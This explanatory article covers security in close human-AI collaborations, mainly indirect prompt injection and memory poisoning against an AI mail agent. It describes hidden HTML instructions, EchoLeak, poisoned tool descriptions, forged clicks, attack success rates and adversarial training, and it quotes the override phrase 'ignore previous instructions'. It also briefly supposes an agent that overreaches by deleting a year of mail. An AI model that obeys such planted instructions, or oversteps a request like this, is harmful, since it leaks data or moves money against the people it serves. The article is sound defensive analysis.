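# Cybersecurity in symbiotic human-AI systems and human-computer interaction

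## What human-AI symbiosis is and why it needs security

Human-AI symbiosis is a close, continuing collaboration between a person and an artificial intelligence system, in which each adds to what the other can do. Its security depends partly on the software, including who can get into the system, what data it holds and what it has permission to do. It also depends heavily on what the person notices, believes, discloses and approves, so it is also a problem for human-computer interaction (HCI), the field that studies how people use computers and how to design them for people.

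Suppose the office manager of a small firm connects an AI system to the company mailbox. It reads and summarises incoming messages, and keeps notes between sessions, such as which suppliers deliver late and how the manager likes to word a refusal. It advises on which messages to answer first and whether an invoice looks right. With the manager's permission, it also sends replies and pays small bills. An assistant is any AI system that a person works with by giving it requests and using its answers. An agent is an assistant that also acts through tools, so this system became an agent when the manager let it send replies and pay bills. It counts as symbiotic AI if the collaboration is close and lasting, the person and the system strengthen each other, and the manager keeps the power to decide.

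Each of those abilities gives an attacker an opening. A stranger can email instructions to the agent, which may follow them as if they came from the manager. Security researchers call this prompt injection. In memory poisoning, the stranger gets a false statement into the agent's notes, such as that a supplier has changed banks, and the damage may come weeks later. Once an attacker has influenced an agent's answers or actions, the agent is a compromised assistant, usually without the manager knowing. The manager then needs what researchers call appropriate reliance, which means accepting the agent's output when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. An agent can also do harm without an attacker. If the manager asks for a tidier inbox and the agent deletes a year of correspondence, it has gone beyond the request, which is called overreach.

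One defence is the approval prompt, which the agent's software shows before an action so that the manager can allow or deny it. People who see many prompts tend to approve them without checking, which is called approval fatigue. Least privilege means giving the agent only the access its task needs, such as access to the mailbox but not the payroll folder. A sandbox is a closed environment that limits which files, networks and programs the agent can reach. Information-flow control tracks where data came from and blocks it from moving where it is not allowed, so that a salary figure cannot end up in a message to a stranger. All of these defences take some of the manager's time or attention, or make work less convenient. Usable security is the study and design of protections that people can understand and will use correctly. It exists because people work around protections that are too burdensome.

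### From Licklider to symbiotic AI

The biological comparison comes from J. C. R. Licklider, an American psychologist who moved into computing. *Man-Computer Symbiosis* (Licklider, 1960) begins with the fig tree and the insect that pollinates it. The tree cannot reproduce without the insect, and the insect cannot eat without the tree. Licklider wanted a similar partnership between people and computers, and distinguished it from two existing arrangements. In one, the machine only extended a human arm or eye. In the other, engineers had tried to automate everything and left human operators to do whatever could not be automated.

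In Licklider's proposed partnership, people would set the goals, form the hypotheses, choose the criteria and judge the results, while machines did the routine work in between. Licklider acknowledged that the evidence for this division was slight. In 1957 he had recorded only his own working hours as a technical person, and found that about 85 per cent of his "thinking" time went on getting into a position to think. For example, he spent hours plotting some graphs, but the relations in them were obvious as soon as he had finished.

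Licklider observed that people give computers instructions that specify courses (each step in order) but give one another instructions that specify goals. A symbiotic computer would have to accept goals, as the mail agent does. When the manager tells it to deal with the overdue invoices, it chooses the steps. This saves the manager effort, but it matters for security because the manager no longer sees the steps, and the goal reaches the agent in ordinary language, the same medium as the mail it reads from strangers.

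Licklider gave people the job of evaluating the machine's contributions but did not consider that somebody might tamper with them. He mentions protection once, noting that time-sharing systems, which let several people use one computer, had arrangements to keep users from "clobbering" programs other than their own. This reflected the risks of 1960, when the most likely source of trouble was another user of the same machine. Licklider also expected the partnership to be temporary. He thought machines would probably outdo the brain at most tasks eventually, and that the interim might last 15 years, or "10 or 500". People find a machine's work harder to evaluate as the machine improves, so the job Licklider gave them would become more difficult.

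The current definition comes from research in human-centred AI, which tries to build systems that are useful, usable, reliable and safe for particular people in a particular setting. *From Human-Centred to Symbiotic Artificial Intelligence*, by Desolda, Esposito and colleagues, surveys that field, concludes that it needs symbiotic systems, defines them, and illustrates the idea with two medical case studies. According to later work by the same group, the definition says that symbiotic AI allows a continuing and deeper collaboration that augments both sides "without hampering human autonomy or AI's performance". Continuity and autonomy matter most for security. Because the collaboration continues, the system accumulates knowledge about its user. The definition doesn't mention attackers, but an attack can reduce the user's autonomy. For example, a manager whose agent is secretly working for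 someone else has lost some control over the firm's affairs, however helpful the agent's output looks.

The term also covers brain interfaces, which connect a computer to a person's nervous system, and collaborative robots, which work beside people. An attack on either can physically harm someone.

### Security in the literature on symbiosis

The research that uses the word "symbiotic" has rather little to offer on security. The most systematic attempt to state what symbiotic AI requires is a literature review by Calvano, Curci and colleagues (2025), in *Building Symbiotic Artificial Intelligence*. They looked for design principles compatible with the AI Act, the European Union's law on artificial intelligence, and ran five queries on Scopus, a large database of academic publications. The queries returned 762 results. After removing duplicates and screening the rest for relevance and quality,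 the reviewers kept 58 papers, from which they drew four principles:

- transparency, which covers explanations of what a system did and people's ability to interpret its output
- fairness, which covers accurate information as well as non-discrimination
- automation level, meaning how far people supervise the system or take part in its decisions
- protection, which covers privacy, safety and security

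Security thus appears as one part of one principle. Calvano and colleagues say that systems should be secure by design, preserve confidentiality, integrity and availability, and be able to recover from external threats. They correctly add that this applies to any system, with or without AI, but their description leaves out what is specific to a close partnership. In the mail agent, security also involves the other three principles. An attacker who hides an action from the manager defeats transparency. One who plants a false bank account violates the requirement of accurate information, which the review places under fairness. Whether the manager or the agent makes the final decision to pay is a question of automation level.

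The search results also show how little literature uses this name. Two broad queries about the AI Act returned 753 of the 762 results, while the query that paired "symbiotic AI" with the act returned one paper. This is limited evidence, because the query required both terms and the review included only work from 2022 to 2024 that dealt with the act in substance. Still, the reviewers complain that most of the papers propose no technical solutions, and that the field, dominated by law and computer science, has underexplored the psychological and behavioural side. Most of the relevant evidence therefore appears under other names, such as human-AI collaboration, trust in automation, agent security and usable security.

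Some years earlier, *Seven HCI Grand Challenges* (Stephanidis, Salvendy et al., 2019) had put human-technology symbiosis in one challenge and ethics, privacy and security in another. It drew on problems that 32 experts proposed and debated in 2018. Its discussion of symbiosis is about keeping people in control, making systems understandable, and testing systems whose behaviour depends on what they have learned. Its discussion of cybersecurity is mostly about connected household devices. An attacker with access to the sensors can learn when somebody is at home, and one with access to the controls can operate doors or alarms.

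Both discussions raise a trade-off that the group called tricky. A system can usually serve people better if it knows more about them, but everything it learns reduces their privacy. The experts wanted each person to set this balance for themselves, and suggested that people should be able to pay for a service with money instead of data. For example, keeping notes makes the mail agent more useful, but a thief would also like to read those notes.

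The group's later review, *Seven HCI grand challenges revisited* (Stephanidis, Salvendy and colleagues, 2025), kept all seven challenges. AI had by then spread through all of them, and the group stressed how closely they connect. It called for systems that are explainable, personalised and privacy-preserving, so that users have more trust and control. The demands for personalisation and privacy still conflict, as they did in 2019. Research venues have begun to cover AI and security together. The topics of HCI International's *HCI-CPT*, a conference on cybersecurity, privacy and trust planned for 2027, include large language models (the kind of AI behind most current assistants) and human oversight of AI systems, alongside phishing and security warnings.

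### Confidentiality, integrity and availability

Security specialists group security failures into three types. Saltzer and Schroeder (1975), in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, listed them as unauthorised release of information, unauthorised modification, and unauthorised denial of use. The corresponding goals are now called confidentiality, integrity and availability.

Confidentiality means that secrets stay secret. The mail agent breaks it if a hidden instruction in a message leads it to forward a contract to a competitor, or if it quotes one client's prices in a reply to another. Integrity means that nobody tampers with data or actions. An attacker violates it by changing the account number on an outgoing payment, inserting a sentence into the agent's notes, or causing a summary to omit an important message. Saltzer and Schroeder pointed out that an intruder can damage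 information without seeing it. Outside attackers of a mail agent are usually in this position, since they can send messages to the mailbox but cannot read it.

Availability means the service keeps working. An attacker can flood the mailbox until the agent falls behind, or send text that causes it to stop on every message. The firm also loses the service if too much protection makes the agent refuse so many legitimate requests that the manager goes back to doing the mail by hand.

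Saltzer and Schroeder define "unauthorised" as contrary to the desire of the person who controls the information. This standard is hard for an agent to meet, because a computer can check whether the agent has permission to send a file, but the permission settings do not record whether the manager wanted this file to go to this person today.

### Usable security and the "weakest link"

Saltzer and Schroeder also wrote down eight principles for designing protection, including least privilege. The last is psychological acceptability, which means the interface should be easy enough that people "routinely and automatically apply the protection mechanisms correctly". They argued that people will make mistakes if they must translate their mental picture of what they want to protect into a very different language of settings and rules. They based the principle on experience building systems, and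 offered all eight as warnings, not absolute rules. A proper test with users came more than twenty years later.

Whitten and Tygar (1999), in *Why Johnny Can't Encrypt*, tested PGP 5.0, a program for encrypting and signing email, because its interface was good by ordinary consumer software standards. They defined security software as usable if its intended users know which security tasks they have to do, can work out how to do them, avoid dangerous errors, and are comfortable enough to keep using it. They expected ordinary good design to fall short of this because security is nearly always a secondary goal for users, who sit down to send email rather than manage keys, and because its rules are abstract. Good feedback is also hard to give, since the correct setting depends on what the user wants, which only the user knows. Finally, a secret exposed even briefly may be permanently compromised,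 and one overlooked weakness can defeat all the other protections.

The experiment's twelve participants were experienced email users, but none could explain public-key encryption, in which each person has a public key that anyone can use to lock a message to them and a private key that opens it. Whitten and Tygar asked the participants to imagine they were coordinating a political campaign and had to send a secret itinerary, signed and encrypted, to five colleagues. Participants had 90 minutes and the manuals. The experimenters played the colleagues and wrote back when something went wrong.

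Three of the twelve participants sent the secret unencrypted. Two of them noticed at once, but the third appeared to believe that the program had encrypted the message automatically. One participant never found out how to encrypt. Of the eleven who did, seven encrypted the message with only their own public keys, so their colleagues could not open it, and another generated a set of keys for each colleague. Error messages from the supposed colleagues helped some of them but left others still confused. In the end, only four of the twelve managed to sign and encrypt a message correctly, according to Sheng and colleagues.

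The study was small, with twelve people and one program, and a laboratory cannot reproduce the months in which someone might learn a tool or ask a friend. Still, it counts against the idea that carelessness explains the failures, because the participants were educated, had a motive, and were trying. The actual cause is less settled. Whitten and Tygar blamed the interface and called for design methods specific to security. Sheng and colleagues report that Simson Garfinkel saw a deeper problem in the way PGP asks people to certify one another's keys. If Garfinkel is right, better icons will not help much, and designers have to remove the task from the user altogether. A 2015 study of Mailvelope, a newer tool that uses PGP, gives this view some support. In the study, as BuzzFeed News reported it, pairs of people tried to write to each other securely. Nine pairs failed, only one of the nine got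 as far as exchanging keys, and one participant would have given up after five minutes and telephoned instead.

In the same year as the PGP study, Adams and Sasse studied passwords at work and also argued against blaming users. They collected 139 questionnaires, about half of them from one technology company, and interviewed 30 people there and at a company in the construction sector. Half of the questionnaire respondents wrote their passwords down, mostly for sensible reasons. They had too many passwords, and their employers made them change these too often to remember. One employee wrote each new password down because it had to be changed every month. Security departments told staff very little about how attackers guess passwords, because they believed that the less people knew the better. They then took the resulting weak passwords as proof that users could not be trusted. People looked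 after their passwords very well when they could see a threat for themselves.

These are self-reports, and employees have an interest in blaming the rules. But the mechanism is plausible, so security departments could make a system less secure by tightening its rules.

The opposing view, that people are the weakest link, was still current twenty years later, when Stephanidis and colleagues located the "main weak point" in the human agent, through error or ignorance. Both sides accept that many breaches involve something a person did, but they disagree about why the person did it and therefore about what to fix. Training can address ignorance, but it helps little when people cannot do a task reliably, and then the task has to change. Their recommendations overlap, since Stephanidis and colleagues asked for usable protections as well as education, and Adams and Sasse wanted employers to explain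 far more to their staff. The early studies favour changing the task first, because motivated people with manuals at hand still failed, but they do not show that good design can take the person out of security entirely. A blog post on a researchers' meeting, *Grand Challenges in Sociotechnical Cybersecurity*, lists making security seamless as an open problem, and notes that this is difficult because security is itself a seam between people and technology.

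### Why an AI partner raises the stakes

Unlike PGP, which did nothing until somebody pressed a button, the mail agent acts on its own, using the manager's authority. Saltzer and Schroeder used the word "principal" for whatever holds permissions in a computer system and is accountable for their use. If the agent works through the manager's account, the manager is the principal, so the mail server accepts the agent's messages, the bank accepts its payments, and the records show the manager's name. An attacker who influences the agent therefore doesn't need to steal a password. Saltzer and Schroeder described a similar problem in 1975, which they called "confinement": letting a borrowed program use data while ensuring that it cannot release them. An expert can inspect a conventional borrowed program before running it, but a mail agent's behavior depends partly on mail that hasn't arrived yet.

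The agent also changes with use. After six months, its notes describe the firm's suppliers, habits and disputes. These notes make the agent better at its job, but they are also worth stealing or corrupting. Because the agent is working from different information by then, a test in the first week can establish only so much about how it will behave in the sixth month. The manager changes too, probably checking every payment at first, then fewer and fewer after a few hundred correct ones.

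That last change may matter most, because the manager's trust decides which errors get through. In the PGP experiment, users could learn of failures without relying on the program, because colleagues wrote back to say they could not open the message. The manager, however, often judges the agent by the agent's own summaries. If an attacker has altered those, the manager, who has the role of evaluator that Licklider gave to humans, is working from evidence the attacker chose. A manager who trusts the agent too much will approve the payment to the wrong account, while one who trusts it too little will ignore its warning about a forged invoice and pay the invoice.

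## Hidden instructions in what an assistant reads

An attacker can corrupt the mail agent's summaries without breaking into the firm's computers, because the mailbox accepts messages from anyone and the agent reads all of them. This attack, called prompt injection, works because language models can't reliably distinguish the instructions they should follow from instructions hidden in the text they read. Nobody has found a way to remove this weakness.

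### From a message to an action

The mail agent runs on a large language model, which produces text by predicting the next token (a word or part of a word) from everything before it. When the manager asks the agent to summarise the morning's mail and pay whatever is due, the agent's software puts the developer's standing instructions and then the manager's request into one long text. As the agent works, the software adds whatever the agent's tools return to that text, including the messages.

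*PIPETTE* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes an assistant as working in a loop. At each step, the model receives its standing instructions, the user's task, its own earlier actions and their results. It then produces some reasoning and perhaps another tool call. The loop ends when the model stops calling tools.

Suppose one message from a stranger contains, below an ordinary enquiry, an instruction for any AI that reads it to forward the latest contract to an outside address. The agent opens the message to summarise it. The instruction is now part of the text the model uses to predict what to do next, and it stays there for every later step. If the model treats the instruction as part of its task, the agent calls its forwarding tool. The request comes from the manager's account, so the mail server sends the contract. The manager still gets a summary, which may not mention the contract.

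Specialists call this indirect prompt injection because the attacker never talks to the AI. In a direct attack, the user tries to override the AI's instructions. As He and colleagues point out, the two call for different defences. If the user is the attacker, the AI can refuse the request. The mail agent has to ignore one sentence and still use the text around it, since the manager wants the enquiry answered and the bills paid. An agent that stops whenever a message looks suspicious keeps the contract safe, but any stranger can then halt the firm's mail by sending such a message.

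### Why a model cannot separate data from instructions

Security engineers have faced a similar problem before. Programs query databases in a language called SQL, and a carelessly written website pastes whatever a visitor types into a search box into an SQL command. A visitor who types a fragment of SQL can then make the database run it. The fix is the parameterised query, in which the program sends the command and the visitor's text separately, so the database never executes the visitor's text.

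In December 2025, David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), warned in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* that comparing the two attacks misleads people. The SQL fix works because a database handles commands and data differently, so engineers can enforce the difference. A language model processes all of its text the same way, by predicting the next token. Developers can train a model to prioritize its user's instructions, mark outside content with tags, or run a detector over incoming text. David C regards all of these as attempts to add a distinction that the underlying technology lacks. They make attacks harder, and some are worth using. Blocking known phrases such as "ignore previous instructions" helps least, because an attacker can reword a sentence in endless ways.

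Even if the software could perfectly separate instructions from data, the mail agent would still have to decide which data to act on. A manager who asks it to deal with overdue invoices wants it to act on what suppliers write, including the amount, the due date and the account number. A forged invoice with a false account number could therefore mislead the agent without containing any instructions.

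David C suggests thinking of the agent as a "confused deputy", the established term for a privileged program that someone without those privileges tricks into acting for them. Engineers can usually fix an ordinary confused deputy, but David C thinks a language model is "inherently confusable", so its owners have to limit how likely an attack is and how much damage it can do.

### The person and the AI read different documents

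An email or web page usually arrives as HTML, a code that a browser or mail program turns into a visible page. The AI often receives the code, or text extracted from it, and either can contain sentences that never appear on the screen. *10 Indirect Prompt Injection Payloads Caught in the Wild* (Sewani, April 2026), by a researcher at the security company Forcepoint, describes instructions aimed at AIs on ten live websites. Some were shrunk to a single pixel in a nearly transparent colour, or hidden with a standard style. Others were in comments, which browsers do not display, or in the page's metadata. One page combined a style that hides text from sighted visitors with a setting that hides it from the screen readers blind people use, so only other software would read it. Another page displayed its command, which was meant to get an AI to delete files, in plain view.

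Injected instructions are usually hidden. Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026) found in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* that about 70 per cent of the injections they collected were in parts of a page or server response that a browser does not render.

Emails can carry hidden instructions too. *An Invisible HTML Payload Silently Hijacked Every Email Summarizer Run* describes an August 2026 laboratory test at Forcepoint. Gibney decided in advance what would count as success, then sent ordinary and doctored emails through an AI summariser. The invisible text took over the summariser in every run. The summariser had no protections, so the test can't be used to estimate how often the attack would work on commercial products, but it does show that the attack needs no special skill when there are no defences.

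Much of what people learn about dangerous email doesn't help against hidden instructions. Phishing training teaches them to look for an odd sender, a strange link or an urgent tone, which assumes they can see the dangerous part. A manager who opens a stranger's message to check it may see only a polite enquiry. The software could display the exact text the model received, but few people would read it, since they asked for a summary to avoid reading.

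Developers who simplify a model's input by reducing pages to plain text can also make injected instructions more likely to work. Khodayari and colleagues ran 5,200 trials in which 13 models summarised pages containing real injections, with each page presented in one of four forms. When the models received plain extracted text, they followed the injected instruction in up to 8 per cent of trials, and the smaller models did worst. When the page kept its structure, the rate was between 0.2 and 1.1 per cent. This is probably because a page's structure helps a model tell where a sentence came from, and a model that can tell it came from a comment has some reason to discount it.

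The best-known case in a commercial product is EchoLeak (CVE-2025-32711), a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that answers questions using a company's mail and documents. Researchers at Aim Security found it, and it became public in June 2025. The attacker sent an employee an email containing instructions for the assistant. The employee did not have to click on anything. When they later asked Copilot about their work, it could retrieve that email along with confidential material. The instructions then led Copilot to put some of the material in a web address that the employee's software loaded automatically, which sent the data to the attacker. Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers and said it knew of no affected customers.

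Hidden instructions can also arrive with the agent's tools. An agent learns what a tool does from a description written in ordinary language by the tool's supplier, which it reads in the same stream of text as everything else. In April 2025 the security company Invariant Labs demonstrated the danger with the Model Context Protocol, a widely used standard for connecting agents to tools. Its researchers offered a tool that appeared only to add numbers, but its description told the agent to first read certain private files and pass along their contents. The agent did so. The user had approved the tool after seeing a simplified account of it, while the model read the whole description. Invariant Labs also warned that a supplier could change the description after the user had approved the tool.

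Agents that operate a web browser face most of these problems at once. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, notes that every page, embedded document, advertisement and script may carry instructions, and that a browser agent can respond by filling in forms, clicking buttons or downloading files. Constantin (2026), in *AI agent security*, reported that four research teams published attacks on AI agents within about ten days in July 2026. One attack worked through an agent's memory. Another, by the company Manifold Security, targeted Claude for Chrome, Anthropic's browser extension, which waits for the user to click before it starts any of nine built-in tasks. The extension did not check whether a person had made the click, so any other extension in the same browser could forge one and have Claude read the user's email, documents and calendar. Manifold rated the flaw as high severity, and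 as critical for users who had set Claude to act without asking, because the reading then happens silently.

A forged click passes off someone else's request as the user's, as prompt injection does, but it involves no hidden text, so it is not prompt injection in the strict sense. It is also much easier to fix, because browsers mark whether a click came from a person or a script and the extension's developers can check that mark, while nothing comparable marks the sentences in an email.

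### How common attacks are

In April 2026 Google published the results of a search for prompt injections in Common Crawl, a public archive that takes monthly snapshots of two to three billion web pages. Its researchers searched for phrases typical of prompt injection, had a language model judge whether each one was out of place on its page, and checked the results by hand. Most of the initial matches were harmless, because articles about prompt injection quote the same phrases.

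Much of what remained was also fairly mild. Some site owners had planted jokes, such as an instruction to change the AI's tone, and some wanted summaries of their pages to include extra context. Others tried to get assistants to recommend their business, or to keep AI systems away, in one case by luring them to a page that never finishes loading. Only a small number of injections were attempts to steal data, and the one Google showed was a site author's experiment. Several others were instructions to delete the files on the user's computer, using methods Google thought unlikely to work.

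Google reported that malicious cases rose by 32 per cent between November 2025 and February 2026. It gave no counts, so the rise could be from 25 cases to 33, which would mean very little, or from 2,500 to 3,300. An increase is still plausible, because agents that can spend money or run commands are better targets than chatbots that can only produce text.

Sewani's ten cases include more obvious crime. One page gave step-by-step instructions for a $5,000 PayPal payment, and another had text meant to steer AI systems to a donation link. Several others read like pranks, such as one page's instruction to write a poem about corn and another's to keep inserting the word "cows". Sewani does not show that any agent obeyed the instructions or that anyone lost money. Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* compared the two companies' findings and noted that neither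 had found sophisticated, coordinated campaigns.

Sewani nevertheless suspects "organized tooling", because unrelated sites used the same wording. But in the larger dataset of Khodayari and colleagues, 54 templates accounted for 95 per cent of all cases, and the most common one, found on 373 hosts, was only an instruction to return random numbers. People copying a joke or a home-made defence against AI crawlers would produce the same pattern, so shared wording may not indicate organized tooling.

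Khodayari and colleagues supply the counts Google left out. They searched 1.2 billion web addresses from Common Crawl and confirmed 12,075 injections on 9,676 pages, or about eight pages in every million. Site operators wrote four-fifths of these injections. Across all their sources, about 4,000 prompts were meant to protect a site's content, 3,000 to identify AI visitors and 1,500 to manipulate someone's reputation. The crawl dates from October 2025, before the period Google compared, so it cannot show whether the rise continued.

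These figures probably understate the risk to the mail agent. Each search began with a list of known phrases, which a competent attacker would avoid. Common Crawl also leaves out private email and pages behind a login. A criminal who wants one firm's contracts has no reason to post the instructions on a public website when they can send them to the firm. The web counts are good evidence that many people are experimenting, but they provide little evidence about targeted attacks.

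### How often attacks succeed

Developers now test their models against prompt injection and publish some of the results in system cards, the technical reports that accompany new models. The usual measure is the attack success rate, the share of tests in which the agent carries out the attacker's task. VentureBeat, The Decoder and TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* reported these figures from the 2026 system cards of Anthropic and OpenAI:

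| Model | Test | Attempts | Success rate | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February) | Restricted coding environment | 200 | 0% | VentureBeat |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Graphical interface, no safeguards | 1 | 17.8% | VentureBeat |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Graphical interface, no safeguards | up to 200 | 78.6% | VentureBeat |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Graphical interface, with safeguards | up to 200 | 57.1% | VentureBeat |
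| Claude Opus 4.8 | Test by the security firm Gray Swan | up to 15 | 5.5% | The Decoder |
| Claude Opus 5 (July) | Test by Gray Swan | up to 15 | 2.0% | The Decoder |
| Claude Opus 5 | Browser agent, 129 scenarios | not given | 0% | The Decoder |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (August) | OpenAI's indirect attacks | average per attempt | 3.77% | TechRepublic |

The tests differ too much to rank the companies, but they show that the setting matters a great deal. The same model had no failures in restricted coding but failed often in a graphical interface. Indirect attacks are also much harder to stop than direct ones. GPT-5.6 Sol failed on only about 0.05 per cent of direct attacks from a model that OpenAI had trained to find such weaknesses.

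Opus 5's record of no failures in 129 scenarios is impressive, but it cannot rule out a small failure rate. If the scenarios were a random sample of real attacks, a model with a true failure rate of 2.3 per cent would still pass all of them about one time in twenty. Real attackers also choose the attacks that work best, so a random sample would underestimate how often they succeed.

Repeated attempts matter because an email costs almost nothing to send. Let *p* be the chance that one attempt succeeds. It fails with probability 1 − *p*, and *k* independent attempts all fail with probability (1 − *p*)^*k*. The chance of at least one success is therefore

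1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

Anthropic once reported that an attacker combining many known techniques succeeded against its browser extension in 1 per cent of attempts, which still represents meaningful risk, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots*. At that rate, if attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in 100 attempts is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63 per cent. In 300 attempts it is about 95 per cent.

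Real attempts are not independent, though. A single attempt against Opus 4.6 succeeded 17.8 per cent of the time. If attempts were independent, the combined success rate would have reached 78.6 per cent by the eighth attempt, but in the test it took 200. Some tasks were probably easy to hijack and others almost impossible, so repetition added little once the easy ones had been hijacked. As an extreme example, if attacks work half the time on one task in 50 and never on the other 49, the average success rate for a single attempt is 1 per cent. Yet 100 attempts on a task picked at random have only about a 2 per cent chance of succeeding at least once, compared with 63 per cent if attempts were independent.

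Dependence between attempts can also help the attacker, who can learn from each failure. In *PISmith* (2026), an attack model that improved through trial and error reached a success rate of 95 per cent against GPT-5-nano, a small OpenAI model on which every prewritten attack had failed. Many firms also use the same model, so an attacker can practise on their own copy and send the manager only the version that worked. A single-attempt rate from a fixed list of attacks is therefore a poor measure of the risk from a persistent attacker. David C recommends that defenders record failed tool calls, because an attacker who is still refining an attack is likely to leave some.

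### Training on more attacks

Developers commonly harden an agent by attacking it themselves. They use an automated tool to generate injections, keep the ones that work, and train the agent to resist them. He and colleagues tested this approach and found that a larger collection of successful attacks often did not produce a safer agent.

The researchers ran two attack tools, PISmith and RL-Hammer, on 560 practice tasks. Against Qwen3-4B, a small open model, PISmith succeeded on 68.75 per cent of the tasks and collected 7,132 working injections. RL-Hammer succeeded on 33.39 per cent and collected 4,282. The researchers then used reinforcement learning to train one copy of the model on each collection, rewarding it only when it completed the user's task without carrying out the attacker's. They tested both copies against three kinds of attack that neither had encountered. The most effective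 of these hijacked the copy trained on PISmith's larger collection in 47.5 per cent of the test tasks, and the other copy in 27.5 per cent.

The larger collection also gave the worse result in two of the other three set-ups, which used a second small model or a different training method. But the evidence is limited because there were only 40 test tasks. The main result is 19 hijacked tasks against 11, and the gap in the other three comparisons was one or two tasks. According to Zorz (2026), in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*, the researchers had also picked those 40 tasks because simple attacks already worked on them. The study refutes the assumption that more attacks always help, but it does not show that they usually hurt.

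The explanation from He and colleagues is convincing. A tool rewarded for success will find one trick that works, such as telling the agent that its user's task is already complete, and use it repeatedly. Both tools have features meant to encourage variety, but these measure differences in wording. RL-Hammer's own developers reported that it could satisfy the measure by changing capital letters or adding irrelevant text. An agent trained on thousands of versions of one trick may learn to resist only that trick.

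He and colleagues propose PIPETTE, a method that rewards new attack strategies. A language model describes how each successful injection redirects the agent, leaving out details such as names and account numbers. The software then breaks these descriptions into a small set of basic strategies and scores, from 0 to 1, how well the strategies found so far explain each new attack. A successful attack receives a bonus of 1 minus that score, so a familiar trick in new words receives almost no bonus.

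Zorz reports that ready-made attacks succeeded an average of less than 0.5 per cent of the time against two small models trained this way. Attackers who kept rewriting their injections for around 250 tries still succeeded on up to 10 per cent of the 40 difficult tasks. It is not yet known whether the method helps as much with the far larger models in commercial agents.

Hardening can also make an agent less useful. In one of the conventional set-ups, with no attacker present, the second small model, Llama-8B, completed 40 per cent of ordinary tasks before training and only 15 per cent afterwards. PIPETTE avoided this on Qwen3-4B, which completed 61.86 per cent of ordinary tasks before training and 64.95 per cent afterwards. That is a difference of three tasks out of 97, so it is safer to conclude that the training did no harm than that it helped.

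### Whether the problem can be solved

Developers have made progress, but OpenAI acknowledged in December 2025 that prompt injection may never be fully solved, as The Decoder noted in its report on the results for Opus 5. David C reached the same view that month. Gavish (2026) of Google wrote in *Google Workspace’s continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections* that this is not a problem that engineers "solve" and then leave behind.

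The low success rates do not contradict these statements. A parameterised query protects a database from every possible input, whereas a success rate describes only the attacks in a particular test, so even a rate of zero does not guarantee that the next attack will fail. David C's argument about tokens explains why nobody can promise complete protection, but it sets no lower limit on how often attacks succeed. Most offices could accept a success rate of one in a billion against determined attackers, but the published rates are far higher.

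The tolerable risk depends on what the agent can do. A hijacked summariser with no other tools can mislead the manager, but a hijacked agent with access to the bank can empty the account. David C advises that a language model may be the wrong technology for a system that cannot tolerate the remaining risk. The history of SQL injection is discouraging, because developers built databases into many websites before they adopted the fix, and a decade of break-ins followed. Developers are now connecting agents to mailboxes and payment systems even though no fix for hidden instructions exists.

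David C also passes on a rule from an online discussion that a model's privileges should drop to those of whoever supplied the information it is processing. An agent reading a stranger's email could then do only what the firm would let a stranger do. This would have protected the contract, but it would also stop the agent from paying a new supplier's invoice while reading it, which is part of the work the manager wanted an agent to do.

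## Attacks on an assistant's memory and on what users disclose

Attackers have reason to steal or falsify the notes that make the mail agent more useful, and a false note can keep doing harm long after the manager deletes the email that introduced it. People also tell chatbots a great deal about themselves, and someone can design a chatbot to get them to reveal more.

### What assistants store

A language model keeps nothing from one conversation to the next, so an assistant's memory is text that its software saves and later adds to the model's input. In some assistants, including ChatGPT, the model decides what to save and calls a tool to save it. In others, a separate program picks out what to keep from the conversation. *Hidden in Memory* (Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues, 2026) describes three ways to retrieve entries. The software can give the model every entry, as ChatGPT does, or have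 a second model choose the relevant ones. It can also convert the request and the entries into lists of numbers that represent their meaning, and pick the closest matches.

*MemoryDojo* (2026), a benchmark for attacks on memory, expresses the cycle in two equations. Let *M*ₜ be the contents of memory after session *t*, *x*ₜ the user's request, and τₜ the full record of the session, including everything the tools returned. The software retrieves the entries *c*ₜ before the session and updates the memory afterwards:

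*c*ₜ = ρ(*M*ₜ₋₁, *x*ₜ)

*M*ₜ = *U*(*M*ₜ₋₁, τₜ)

ρ stands for whatever method the software uses to retrieve entries, and *U* for whatever method it uses to save them. Once the agent has read a stranger's email, the email is part of τₜ, so it can affect what the software saves. Because the software builds each version of the memory on the previous one, a false entry can stay until something removes it.

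Users request few of the memories that ChatGPT saves. In *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait*, Dash, Wu and colleagues (2026) analysed the chat histories of 80 regular users and found that only 84 of the 2,050 memory entries, or 4 per cent, followed a request to remember something. They identified requests by searching for words such as "remember" and "save", so they may have missed some indirect ones, but probably too few to change the conclusion.

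About 28 per cent of the entries contained personal data as European law defines it, and 52 per cent contained psychological details, such as a fear of failure in career decisions. More than half of the users had entries with especially sensitive data, most often about health, although OpenAI's policy is that ChatGPT should not store such data unless the user asks. These percentages are approximate because a language model labelled the personal data and agreed with human annotators only 74 per cent of the time.

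### How one false entry affects many sessions

Suppose a stranger's email tells the agent to record that one of the firm's suppliers has changed banks. The attack then has three stages, all of which must succeed. First, the agent has to save the claim while it processes the mail. Next, the software has to retrieve the entry in a later session, most likely when the manager wants to pay that supplier. Finally, the agent has to send the money to the new account. The attacker also needs the agent not to mention the new entry, or the manager may delete it.

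An ordinary prompt injection ends with its conversation, since the next one starts without the hostile text. A poisoned memory entry can come back whenever it is relevant, so one successful attack may redirect every later payment meant for a supplier. By then, the email that planted the entry is no longer in front of the model, and the entry looks like something the agent learned in its normal work. A filter that scans the day's mail will find nothing. The entry may not even share any wording with the email, because memory software often summarises and rewrites what it saves, as *Transferable End-to-End Optimization for Indirect Long-Term Memory Poisoning in LLM Agents* (2026) points out.

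The delay also makes testing harder. In Homeland Security Newswire's *AI Agents Can Now Remember and Hackers Can “Poison” Their Memories*, a researcher describes 2,614 simulated attacks in which some agents behaved normally at each step and went wrong only in later interactions.

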